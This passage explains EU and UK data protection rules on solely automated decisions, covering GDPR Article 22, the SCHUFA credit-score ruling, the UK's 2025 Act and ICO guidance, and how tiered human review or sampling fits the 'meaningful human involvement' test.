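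Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law allows them or if the person explicitly consents. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Adding a person who nearly always follows the score may therefore not be enough to avoid the rule.

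The UK loosened its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its guidance that a reviewer's part must be active rather than token. Reviewers need the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and they should weigh it against the other information available.

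This test applies to each decision, not to the scheme as a whole. Decisions in an auto-accept tier are solely automated even if people check every output in the next tier. A random audit does not change this for the outputs it leaves out. A tier with full review could also fail the test if reviewers approve whatever they see, and a low catch rate on planted errors would be strong evidence that they do.
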